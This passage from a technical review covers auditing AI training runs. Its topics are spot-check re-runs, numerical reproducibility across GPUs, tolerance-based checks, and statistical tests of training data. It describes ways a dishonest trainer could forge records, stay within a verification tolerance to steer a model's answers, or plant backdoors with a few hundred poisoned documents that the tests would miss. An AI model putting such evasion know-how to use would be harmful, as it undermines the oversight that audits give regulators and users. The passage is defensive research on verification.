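Chang and colleagues tested this with three image models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, comparing the honest record with seven forged ones each time. With the largest artificial sets, of 500 or 1,000 images, the honest record ranked first in all six settings, 7% to 41% ahead of the best forgery. With smaller sets, at least one forgery ranked above it in six of the ten combinations they report. They have no strict security proof and have not tested language models, and most methods for constructing such artificial data are designed for images. The test also only ranks rival claims, so a regulator with one record from one company would need a pass mark, which the experiments don't provide.

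Most of these schemes were designed to settle who owns a model or who has earned a reward, but a regulator faces a trainer who did train the model and has the true transcript, yet may hand over a false one. Shavit suggests that the trainer commit to the settings and batches before training starts. The trainer then could not tailor a false transcript to the final weights, because those weights would not exist at the time of the commitment. This looks like the most promising fix for large audited runs, but Shavit left the search for an efficient method with a security proof to others.

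### SciCheck's 2,700 runs

The November 2026 experiments by Nguyen and colleagues test random sampling more directly. In their system, SciCheck, one scientist trains a model and another verifies the run. The experiments used three kinds of small network: a simple classifier for particle-physics data (a multilayer perceptron), a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce images of handwritten digits. Each came in sizes of about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters.

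The main experiment had 1,620 runs, a quarter of them honest. Another 1,080 runs were controls in which only the verifier's own training changed, and they made no difference to the share of cheats that passed. The dishonest trainers did one of three things, each at a severity s of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5:

- They flipped the sign of a share s of the gradient's entries in every batch.
- They corrupted a share s of the training examples, for instance by swapping cat and dog labels.
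- They stopped training early and made up the last share s of the run.

The verifier drew 10 segments of 50 steps from each run and re-ran them. To score each segment, it measured the distance between the re-run's final weights and the recorded ones, then divided it by the distance the weights had moved during the re-run. It set the tolerance at ten times the largest error it found when re-running segments of its own training.

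SciCheck rejected every run with flipped signs or corrupted examples. This was expected, because both kinds of tampering affected every segment, so any sample would include a tampered one. The experiments did not test runs in which the trainer corrupted only a few batches.

Fabricated runs are the real test of the sampling formula. For the steps it had skipped, the trainer submitted its last genuine checkpoint again and again. The recorded weights stood still while the re-run weights moved, which gives a score of exactly 1, and no tolerance in the experiment was higher than 0.84. A fully fabricated segment therefore always failed if the verifier drew it. With 10 draws, the bound (1 − s)^q predicts that at most 35%, 3% and 0.1% of fabricated runs should pass at the three severities. The measured shares, from 45 runs for each combination, were:

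| Fabricated share s | Predicted ceiling | Perceptron | Convolutional network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35% | 38% | 49% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of these figures are as close to the prediction as one can expect from 45 runs. The exception is the convolutional network at s = 0.1, where 22 runs passed. Nguyen and colleagues traced each of them and found that in 21, none of the 10 draws had landed on a fabricated segment. Each run had only 83 segments, and the exact formula for drawing without replacement gives a 30% chance of missing all the fabricated ones, or about 13 runs out of 45. If the draws are independent, 21 or more misses would happen about 1% of the time. But the table has nine results, so one outlier is not strong evidence that anything was wrong with the draws.

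The 22nd run passed for a different reason. The verifier had drawn the segment in which training stopped, but the trainer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the score of 0.58 was within the run's tolerance of 0.65.

The tolerance was this high because graphics chips do not always carry out convolutions in exactly the same way twice, and the factor of ten magnified the difference. For convolutional networks, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a segment's recorded final weights can be off by most of the distance the weights moved and still pass. The spot check wrongly rejected 3% of the honest convolutional runs and none of the others. The bad segment that passed came from the convolutional network, the only one that was hard to reproduce.

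The check is unlikely to catch a single altered segment. The runs had between 83 and about 660 segments, so a random sample of 10 has only a 1.5% to 12% chance of including the altered one.

### Why gradient statistics missed the fabricated runs

Before any spot check, SciCheck compares statistics from the submitted run with those from the verifier's own reference run. For every batch, the trainer reports 15 or 16 numbers, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. If this comparison worked well enough, a verifier could do without checkpoints.

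SciCheck catches strong sign flips with a statistic called the "effective signal", the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average squared entry. Flipping signs doesn't change the squares but pulls the average towards zero. If a share s of the signs is flipped, the average is multiplied by 1 − 2s, so the effective signal falls to (1 − 2s)² of its honest value: 64% at s = 0.1, 16% at 0.3 and zero at 0.5. SciCheck rejects a run whose effective signal is below 40% of the verifier's. It caught all the flips at 0.3 and 0.5 this way, but at 0.1 it caught 29% of them on the convolutional network and none on the other two.

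This method can barely distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones. The trainers filled the missing part of the record with slightly varied statistics from their last genuine epoch, so the numbers came from honest training. Nguyen and colleagues tried three anomaly detectors. Given one fabricated and one honest run, each detector rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One of the same detectors worked well on runs with corrupted examples, picking them out 98% of the time on the perceptron and every time on the autoencoder.

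A better detector would not help much, because the trainer supplies the statistics and could submit those of a separate honest run. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the verifier recompute the statistics of each segment it re-runs and compare them with the reported ones, though this would cover only the sampled segments. In their experiments, the statistics did not improve on the spot check alone for two of the networks. For the convolutional network, they made the overall result slightly worse by causing more false alarms.

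Verification with SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model, mostly because the verifier's reference run is a full-length training run. The spot check never took more than 1.4 seconds. For the perceptron with 300,000 parameters, retraining took 25 seconds, the whole verification 52 seconds and the spot check 0.4 seconds.

### From small models to large ones

SciCheck's largest network has about a millionth as many parameters as a frontier language model. The arithmetic of random draws still applies to larger models because it does not depend on model size, but it was also the part that least needed an experiment. Once a trainer has committed to weights that do not change for 50 steps, almost any check would catch it. Nguyen and colleagues tested only this kind of fabrication, and not logs built to survive a re-run, which broke Proof-of-Learning. They also did not implement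 the commitments, and they drew the segments at the start of each run. This might matter if a trainer tries to exploit the draws, though not if the trainer ignores them.

Whether honest segments can be reproduced closely enough is much less certain for large models. The best evidence so far comes from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, who audited low-rank fine-tuning of language models. They re-ran 2,100 training steps of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched the record to the last bit. The verifier then needs neither a tolerance nor a reference run to set one. In return, both sides have to use the same type of chip and the same software, and the trainer has to run in a deterministic mode. With record-keeping included, this slowed the training of 7-billion-parameter models by 13% to 50%. (*OVIG* takes the other route and allows for differences between chips.)

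This is encouraging, but these runs had at most 300 steps and trained only a small add-on to each model. Pre-training changes every weight and spreads the work over thousands of chips, which have to combine their results at every step. The experiments do not show that such a run can be repeated bit for bit, or that a verifier could obtain enough matching chips to try.

Xia and colleagues also ran one complete audit on a 7-billion-parameter model. In a run of 100 steps, they planted a false loss report, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. The verifier drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. At the eighth, the trainer had reported that the weights did not move, but the re-run showed that they did, so the verifier rejected the run and stopped. It found the false loss report and the skipped update only when the researchers pointed it to those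 steps.

The audit took 145 seconds even though it ended early, and the training took 363. Checking a step means starting from the last checkpoint before it, so eight draws led to 34 re-run steps. The audit would take a smaller share of the training time in a longer run, because the number of draws needed to detect a given fraction of cheating hardly grows with the length of the run. However, Proof-of-Learning saves a checkpoint once per epoch, which is too infrequent for large language models because they often train on most of their data only once. Their trainers would have to save the full state of the run many times per epoch.

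Xia and colleagues also revisited the idea of checking suspicious steps first, combining it with random draws. Their verifier ranks all steps by sudden changes in the reported loss and by unusually large or small weight changes. It takes about 80% of its sample from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the other steps. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with sample sizes that gave at least a 90% chance of drawing a bad step. When the trainer had quadrupled the learning rate in five of 100 steps, the verifier needed 12 draws instead of 37, and the audit took 49% less time. With ten such steps, the audit took 67% less time.

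When the trainer had skipped five updates instead, none ranked near the top. The verifier then needed 46 draws instead of 37, and the audit took 38% longer than with plain random sampling. Xia and colleagues could choose the right sample sizes only because they knew where the bad steps were, which a real verifier would not. The trainer can also make its reported numbers look as smooth as it likes. The ranking can save time when a trainer cheats carelessly, but against a careful cheat the verifier can rely only on draws from the whole run.

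## Numerical differences between an honest run and its re-run

Two honest runs of the same training step often end with slightly different weights, so a verifier cannot treat every mismatch as cheating. One solution is to make both runs add their numbers in exactly the same order, so that any difference shows that something went wrong. The other is to measure how much honest runs differ and accept differences up to that size.

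### Why the last digits differ

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in single precision, a common 32-bit format. The chip rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example with three numbers:

(10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶

On the first line, the chip rounds 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸, and the small number disappears.

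A graphics chip (GPU) splits long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can vary even between runs on the same chip. The usual source of this variation is the backward pass of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Hundreds of processors each compute a share of the same gradient and add it to a running total as soon as they finish, which doesn't always happen in the same order. When Qiang and colleagues repeated one backward pass ten times, the largest deviation in a gradient entry averaged 0.00024 or 0.00049, depending on the type of attention. The deviation was zero when they fixed the order of addition.

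Different GPU models can give different results for the same computation, even if each gives the same result every time. They differ in how many processors and how much fast memory they have, so their software divides the same matrix multiplication differently. This can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the sum is rounded. A new version of a kernel (the program for one operation on a GPU) can also change the order, as can spreading a layer over eight chips instead of one.

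*OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a pre-training run that outsiders can audit step by step, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. Determinism means that one machine always gives the same result, and bitwise reproducibility means that different machines all give the same result. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software offers only determinism. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that PyTorch, a widely used library, guarantees this only within one release on one platform.

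### What a tolerance lets through

Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small difference carries into the next gradient and can grow, as it did in Jia and colleagues' experiments.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found similar growth in the differences between runs on different chips. They trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, and fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on three types of Nvidia GPU. The weights drifted further apart as training went on, even though the software, random seed and deterministic settings were the same. Models that diverge this way can give very different predictions even when they are equally accurate overall.

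A verifier who compares weights therefore needs a larger tolerance for longer segments, and a trainer can exploit whatever the tolerance allows. The experiments in *OVIG* show how useful this can be to a trainer who wants the model to give a particular wrong answer to a chosen question. At each step, the trainer computed the honest gradient and a second gradient that favoured the wrong answer, then added as much of the second to the first as the check would allow. The questions were easy targets because the honest model only just preferred the right answer.

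The check in this test was a version of Proof-of-Learning's rule, with a limit on the distance between recorded and re-run weights. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded without breaking the limit:

| Steps between checkpoints | BERT (text classifier) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (image classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
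| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

On Qwen3-4B, the attack went from never working to always working when checkpoints were saved less often. The image classifier was vulnerable even when the verifier compared single steps. Checking more segments would not have exposed the attack, because the tampered segments passed the check.

### The cost of repeating a run exactly

If the trainer and the verifier use the same chips and software, they can get identical results by fixing the order of every addition. This slows training because some processors must wait their turn. Qiang and colleagues report that the deterministic backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a popular attention program, handles up to 37.9% less work per second than the ordinary one. They rearranged the work to reduce the waiting, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. For a whole block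 of a model, where attention is only part of the work, the gain averaged about 5%.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost over whole training steps of Llama 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H100 chips:

| Tokens per sequence | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
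| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Attention accounts for most of the overhead, and its share of the work rises with the length of the text. The overhead in *ReplayAudit* was higher, but that figure included record-keeping.

These measurements used a layout in which each chip stores part of the weights and processes its own share of the batch. Frontier runs usually add tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix multiplications across several chips, so the chips must add up their partial results in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that Nvidia's fast method for this addition no longer gives repeatable results when the data exceed 128 megabytes. They found two repeatable settings, which lose 64% and 89% of the bandwidth.

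The paper estimates that the better setting could make each training step take 6% to 10% longer. It suggests that the actual slowdown may be small because chips can communicate and compute at the same time, but it doesn't test this on a full training step. Its worked example doesn't settle the matter because it uses a 100-megabyte transfer, which the fast method can already repeat exactly. The paper proposes a custom program that always adds the eight chips' results in the same order.

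According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the training software of at least one frontier model, DeepSeek-V4, is deterministic from end to end. To reproduce a run exactly, a verifier would still need the same software and matching chips, possibly years after the run.

### Exact replay on different chips

Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to repeat a run on a different type of GPU. Their trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds the output of every layer to 32 bits. Differences between chips first appear in the last digits, so rounding removes nearly all of them.

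Rounding to 32 bits fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers. Suppose two chips round to one decimal place, and one gets 0.2499999 while the other gets 0.2500001. The results are 0.2 and 0.3, so rounding has made the difference larger. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor follows the log whenever its own chip would have rounded the other way. When a value is safely close to a 32-bit number, the trainer marks its log entry as one to ignore.

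With this method, the final weights were identical for every pairing of the three GPU types, for both ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) and GPT-2 (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The auditor needed about 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which ones the auditor will need, so it has to log roughly 90 million values per step for GPT-2 and 460 million for ResNet-50.

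After compression, the ResNet-50 log takes more than 90 megabytes per step, about as much as the model's weights. Over the full run of roughly 78,000 steps, it totals around 7 terabytes, for a very small model. The GPT-2 log takes only about 20 megabytes per step.

A dishonest trainer could also choose the rounding directions to its own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer still could not plant a backdoor of its choice, because it can only pick among models that the declared data and settings could produce. They leave a full analysis to later work.

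*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the log by fixing the order of addition on every chip. It uses RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn. To multiply two matrices, RepOps computes the entries of the result in parallel but adds up the products within each entry one after another. On an Nvidia A100, RepOps made training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters take 67% longer and low-rank fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model take 126% longer. On an older chip, the T4, training the smaller model took almost five times as long.

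RepOps, as described, works only in 32-bit precision and on one GPU at a time. Developers mostly train large models in 16-bit or lower precision, which is much faster on AI chips, so RepOps would slow their training by more than these figures.

More recent work has overcome some of these limits. The tools published with *OPEN-1B* can check any step of its pre-training run on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. *CertiSum* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for 200 steps on AMD and Nvidia chips, using either one chip or four. The runs had identical losses at every step and identical final weights and optimizer states, down to the last bit. But the four-chip layout did not split any sum across chips, so the experiment did not test the step that makes tensor parallelism hard to repeat.

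### Searching for the disputed step

If honest runs match exactly, two parties who disagree about a run can find where their results first differ. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor repeats the entire training and builds a Merkle tree from its own checkpoints. If the tree's root matches the trainer's, the two runs agree at every checkpoint. Otherwise, the auditor and trainer compare hashes further down the tree.

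If the trainer cheated between W₂ and W₃ in the tree with four checkpoints, W₁ to W₄, the hash for the left half, which covers W₁ and W₂, is the same in both trees. The problem must be in the right half, where the hashes of W₃ already differ. Both sides thus accept W₂ but disagree about W₃, so a judge only has to re-run the segment from W₂ to W₃ to see who is right. In a tree with a million checkpoints, the search takes about twenty comparisons. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash fails the audit.

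Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, narrows a dispute between trainers to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication. A client gives the same job to at least two trainers. If their results differ, a referee compares their hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and finds the first mismatch. The trainers then re-run the segment leading up to that checkpoint, saving 20 more closely spaced checkpoints, and the referee compares the hashes again. In a run of 8,000 steps, this narrows the dispute to 400 steps, then 20, then one. Each trainer repeats only 420 steps, or about 5% of the run.

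Each trainer lists hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the disputed step. The referee finds the first operation where the lists differ and, if the trainers disagree about its output, recomputes it. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model, so the client can act as referee.

A search of this kind finds even one altered step, which a random audit would usually miss. But someone honest has to repeat the whole run, which at least doubles the computing. If all the trainers in Verde are dishonest, the referee rejects all but one of them and accepts the false result of the one that remains.

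Having a second party repeat the training may be acceptable for a fine-tuning job that several cloud providers could do. For a frontier run, the second party would need a comparable cluster and access to the developer's weights and data, and the only organisations with such clusters are likely to be competitors or rival governments. Random audits are more realistic there, although they are weak against small changes. Searching for the first operation where two runs disagree could still be useful within an audit. If a re-run of a sampled segment fails and the trainer blames the verifier's machine, a third party could recompute only that operation.

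The search for the first difference between two runs usually requires exact replay, because otherwise it would stop at a harmless rounding difference. *TAO* (2025) describes a version that sets a separate tolerance for each operation. When the search has narrowed the dispute to one operation, the result is checked against a mathematical limit on rounding error or, where that limit is too loose, decided by a committee vote.

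### A tolerance for gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* allows for differences between chips but aims to set a tolerance too tight for a cheater to exploit. A verifier re-runs a sampled segment to get its own version of the segment's final weights. It then computes two gradients on the same batch of data, one with its own weights and one with the recorded weights, and compares them entry by entry. It takes the size of the differences at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The segment passes only if the difference at every one of these percentiles is below that percentile's limit, in both absolute and relative terms.

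*OVIG* examines the full distribution of differences because a single overall distance can hide tampering that affects only a few entries. It compares gradients rather than weights because some parts of the weight update, such as a cap on the size of the gradient, can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights.

To set limits on these differences, somebody honestly trains a few segments before the job starts, repeats them on different chips and records the largest differences. The experiments used nine models of Nvidia chip and one from AMD. For real audits, *OVIG* multiplies the limits by three.

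Even without this margin, limits set from the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps over the next 3,000. Differences tend to be largest early in training, so limits set then remain safe later. With the margin, limits set on one GPU never rejected honest segments from another in a test with three GPUs. Changing the dataset had a larger effect. Limits set on a collection of mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a general instruction dataset. At that rate, checking 29 independently drawn segments per run would reject about a quarter of honest runs.

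*OVIG* then tried four kinds of cheating:

- leaving out a tenth of each batch;
- reusing a gradient from an earlier step;
- computing in 16-bit precision instead of the declared 32-bit;
- slightly altering the inputs, for example by changing one token.

The trainer tampered with 200 of 1,000 segments in each test, and none of the tampered segments passed. With one step per segment, the differences were typically 700 to 2 million times the limit.

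The attack that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer is a harder test, because the trainer knows the limits and stays within them. Without any check, it succeeded for 86% of the questions on Qwen3-4B and for all of them on the two classifiers. Under *OVIG*'s limits it never succeeded, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. On Qwen3-4B, 100 steps of tampering moved the median question about one 70,000th of the way to the wrong answer. If every 100 steps had the same effect, changing that answer would take about seven million steps. This is reassuring, but a different attack might achieve more within the same limits.

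*OVIG* claims to catch only "gradient-visible" deviations, those that push the difference in gradients over the limit. It also excludes attacks on the optimizer's state, although it checks that the recorded state is consistent with the re-run. This exclusion is a serious gap because language models are usually trained with optimizers that keep such a state. The verifiers also see the training data, and the customer has to trust that most verifiers are honest and that nobody tampered with the calibration.

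Wide spacing between checkpoints makes the method practical by reducing storage. *OVIG* estimates the storage and computing needed for a million-step run that trains a small part of Qwen3-4B, with 24.9 million parameters. Saving the trained weights after every step would take about 91 terabytes, while saving them every 2,000 steps would take 46 gigabytes. With 2,000-step segments and five verifiers, the audit would add 3.1% to the computing if each verifier re-ran 1% of the segments, 14.3% at 5%, and 42.4% at 15%.

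The 14.3% does not include the calibration. It also looks low, because five verifiers who each repeat 5% of the run would add 25% if re-running a step took as much computing as the original. Since 5% is 25 of 500 segments, a single altered segment has a 95% chance of not being drawn. *OVIG* relies on the trainer's deposit to deter the trainer from taking that chance.

### Hardware errors in honest runs

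Sometimes a chip miscalculates without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to such errors, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained the same models on them and on healthy machines. With a fixed order of operations, the healthy machines produced identical results, so any difference came from a fault. The faults were irregular, and some machines went long stretches without one. In the worst step, the error in the gradient was about 5% of the gradient's size. In pre-training, the loss stayed close to normal, but the faulty machines ended up with different weights from the healthy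 ones. On some faulty machines, the loss jumped during fine-tuning, which sometimes ruined the model.

If a segment fails its re-run, the verifier can repeat it on another machine to rule out a fault in its own hardware. A fault in the trainer's hardware is harder to handle, because the recorded segment is wrong and even an honest trainer cannot reproduce it. Suppose such faults went unnoticed in six of a run's 1,000 segments. An audit of 29 randomly chosen segments would include at least one faulty segment 16% of the time, and an audit of 299 would do so 88% of the time.

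The best remedy is for the trainer to find the errors before committing to the record. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, recompute the latest step whenever they detect a suspicious weight update. This worked well on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. But some harmful errors are hard to notice at first. When Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, deliberately introduced errors, those in the part of attention that decides which tokens to relate barely moved the loss at first, yet had the largest effect on it at the end of training. They therefore compute this part twice and use checks that need less computation elsewhere, which slows training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

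Both methods look for errors that could harm the model. A verifier who demands exact agreement would also reject a segment over a harmless error, unless the trainer had computed everything twice or the rules allowed small unexplained mismatches. Allowing mismatches would reintroduce a tolerance that a cheating trainer could also use.

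## What statistical tests can confirm about the training data

Re-running a segment can show which data went into it, but gives no information about segments that nobody re-runs. If a trainer uses undeclared data in 5% of the segments of a 10-trillion-token run, or 500 billion tokens, an audit of 29 random segments has a 23% chance of missing all of it. A verifier who wants evidence about every segment needs a test that takes far less computing than training does.

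*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced statistical tests of training data under the name Proof-of-Training-Data. The tests rely on a model doing slightly better, for a while, on text it has just trained on. As with re-running, the verifier has to see the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues assume a more determined opponent than Proof-of-Learning did, because a dishonest trainer may use more compute on a forgery than the training took. They have not proved that their tests catch every such forgery, and they describe the tests as a first proposal.

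### The memorization test

Before training, the trainer sets some texts aside. The model never trains on these held-out texts, so they show how well it handles unfamiliar text of the same kind. For a training text d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

Some texts are easier to predict than others, so a single value means little. The verifier therefore compares the checkpoints before and after segment i:

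Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average loss on held-out texts falls from 3.20 to 3.18 over a segment because the model is still improving in general. On a sample of the texts the trainer claims to have used in this segment, the average loss falls from 3.21 to 3.13. Average memorization rises from −0.01 to 0.05, so Δ is 0.06. If the trainer had made up the second checkpoint or trained on unrelated texts, both losses would have changed by about the same amount and Δ would be close to zero.

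The verifier computes these losses itself from the checkpoints, so the trainer cannot invent them, whereas it could invent the batch statistics that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

The same numbers help to detect a trainer who used only part of a segment's declared texts. By definition, a tenth of the held-out texts have a Δ in the lowest tenth of the held-out values. Texts that the model did train on rarely fall that low. Suppose 1% of them do, and the trainer skipped half of the segment. The skipped half behaves like held-out text, so the share of the segment's texts in the lowest tenth is

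0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%

The verifier divides this by 10% and concludes that the trainer skipped at most about 55% of the texts. For an honest segment, the same calculation gives at most 10%. The figure is only an upper limit, so a high one does not prove that texts are missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to re-run. The calculation also assumes that the trainer skipped texts at random, so the estimate could be wrong if the trainer left out one particular kind of text, such as all the safety examples.

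### A random seed made from the data

A forger can also work backwards from a finished model. Some of the attacks on Proof-of-Learning constructed data that would push the weights along an invented path, and others chose "random" starting weights that happened to lie close to the final ones. Choi and colleagues respond by taking the starting weights and the order of the data out of the trainer's hands. The trainer hashes every text, adds a number r of its choice, and hashes the whole list again to get a seed:

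s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the texts. The last texts in that order become the held-out set, so the trainer cannot choose those either. Changing one letter of any text changes the starting weights, the order and the held-out set. A forger who adjusts a text to produce a useful gradient therefore gets a different run, in which the text appears at a different point and the weights are no longer the ones it was adjusted for.

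The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints fit this order. It counts how many of the texts that the seed assigns to a segment have a larger Δ than the median training text. If the order were wrong, about half would. If 600 out of 1,000 do, the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a billion. A trainer could try billions of values of r in search of an order that fits by luck, so the verifier should require stronger evidence, which takes only a few thousand texts. For 3,000 out of 5,000, the probability is below 10⁻⁴⁰.

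If the checkpoints fit the reported dataset, the trainer almost certainly did not invent it after the fact. The weak point is the starting weights, because Choi and colleagues argue only informally that nobody can find a seed from which honest training leads to a model chosen in advance. The argument fails for simple linear models, which reach the same final weights from any starting point. Large networks can reach very many different final weights, so such a search looks hopeless, though nobody has proved that it is.

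### What the GPT-2 experiment found

Choi and colleagues tested all this on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained it for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass through the data. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments.

The verifier sampled 1% of the texts in each segment. For each segment, it needs four sets of losses: the sampled texts before and after the segment, an equal number of held-out texts, and an equal number of training texts from the whole run. Calculating a loss takes only a forward pass, which uses about a third as much computing as training on the same text. The total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the computing used for training. Re-running one of the 18 segments would add 5.6%, so the computing required depends mostly on how many segments look suspicious.

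In the honest run, average memorization of each segment was highest at the checkpoint saved right after it. The forgeries looked different:

- **Omitted data.** The trainer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment. Over 20 random seeds, the estimate of the skipped share consistently separated even the smallest omission from honest training.
- **Joined runs.** The record switched from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint, which would hide whatever data the second run had used up to then. As in Jia and colleagues' tests, the weights jumped at the join. The later checkpoints also showed no trace of the segments before it, whereas an honest model still remembers them faintly.
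- **Interpolated checkpoints.** To avoid a jump, the trainer filled the gap with weighted averages of two real checkpoints. It could choose them so that the loss on held-out text looked perfectly normal, but the memorization peaks were missing.

A more careful forger could train each interpolated checkpoint briefly on the declared texts to create the missing peaks. In their preprint, Choi and colleagues suggest that this would move the weights far enough to look suspicious. That is plausible, but a verifier would want it tested, since Proof-of-Learning also looked safe until people tried to break it.

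### Does the effect survive in larger models?

Choi and colleagues looked at Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. The memorization peaks were clearer in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. In the smaller model, they faded towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, but in the larger one they remained visible.

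In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured how well finished models of up to 3.9 billion parameters predict each batch they trained on. The models did better on batches from certain parts of the run, but this advantage shrank as the number of training tokens per parameter rose, and it also seemed to shrink with very large batches. GPT-2 in the experiment above saw about 70 tokens per parameter, while developers train some small models on thousands. A verifier of such a small model should expect to sample more than 1% of the texts, although the result does not carry over directly because Bergsma and colleagues did not compare neighbouring checkpoints.

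A verifier with many texts can detect even a very faint trace of the training order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that finished models assign slightly higher probabilities to texts that came later in training. The correlation between these probabilities and the training order was typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but with up to a million short passages it was far too consistent to be chance. It usually survived fine-tuning. In tests of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases.

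The same test turned up a false claim about the training data of a model that researchers often use. EleutherAI trained some Pythia models on a dataset called the Pile and others on a copy with duplicates removed. According to its documentation, one model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on the copy, but its probabilities follow the order of the original Pile. The odds of this happening by chance are about 1 in 10⁶⁰. The false claim was probably an honest mistake. Finding it required only the finished model and the published data orders, without re-running any of the training.

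A dishonest trainer who can choose the claimed order after training could cheat the test by sorting the texts by how well the model predicts them. Setting the order with a seed derived from the dataset would prevent this. Kuditipudi and colleagues also suggest that a developer who wants to keep its data secret could disclose the order of only one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. This would confirm that the model trained on those articles but would not show what else it trained on.

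These tests don't work well for a single document. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used some of the strongest known methods for telling whether a pre-trained model had seen a given text. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, these methods would pick the training text less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing.

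### Data that the trainer does not mention

A verifier can test whether the trainer left out declared data by measuring the model's loss on those texts. It cannot use this test to find undeclared data that the trainer added, because it has never seen those texts. A trainer can derive the seed from the declared dataset, follow the prescribed order, and still insert extra batches, and the model will show normal memorization of all the declared texts.

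Choi and colleagues tried this by adding either 50% more web text or 5% more text in the form of code to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. As expected, the memorization test showed no difference. The additions were detectable only because the weights moved noticeably further in that segment than in its neighbours, and a re-run confirmed the mismatch.

The trainer has several ways to avoid such a spike. It could drop an equal amount of declared data, but the test for omitted data may detect this. It could spread the extra data evenly over the run, but then almost any segment the verifier re-runs will contain some of it. It could secretly lower the learning rate for a while, which Choi and colleagues leave for others to study. The simplest way is to add very little data, and they acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest addition to a few segments.

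A backdoor can require very little training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to reliably plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, making them fail when a trigger appears. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, or roughly 420,000 tokens at the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The smallest addition in the GPT-2 experiment was about 25 million tokens, 60 times as much.

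More demanding backdoors seem to need more poisoned documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) targeted models that act as agents and found that 250 documents had no effect on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, although it ran each setting only once. But the statistical tests would have to improve a great deal to detect even a few times as many documents, and they also can't detect a small direct edit of the weights.

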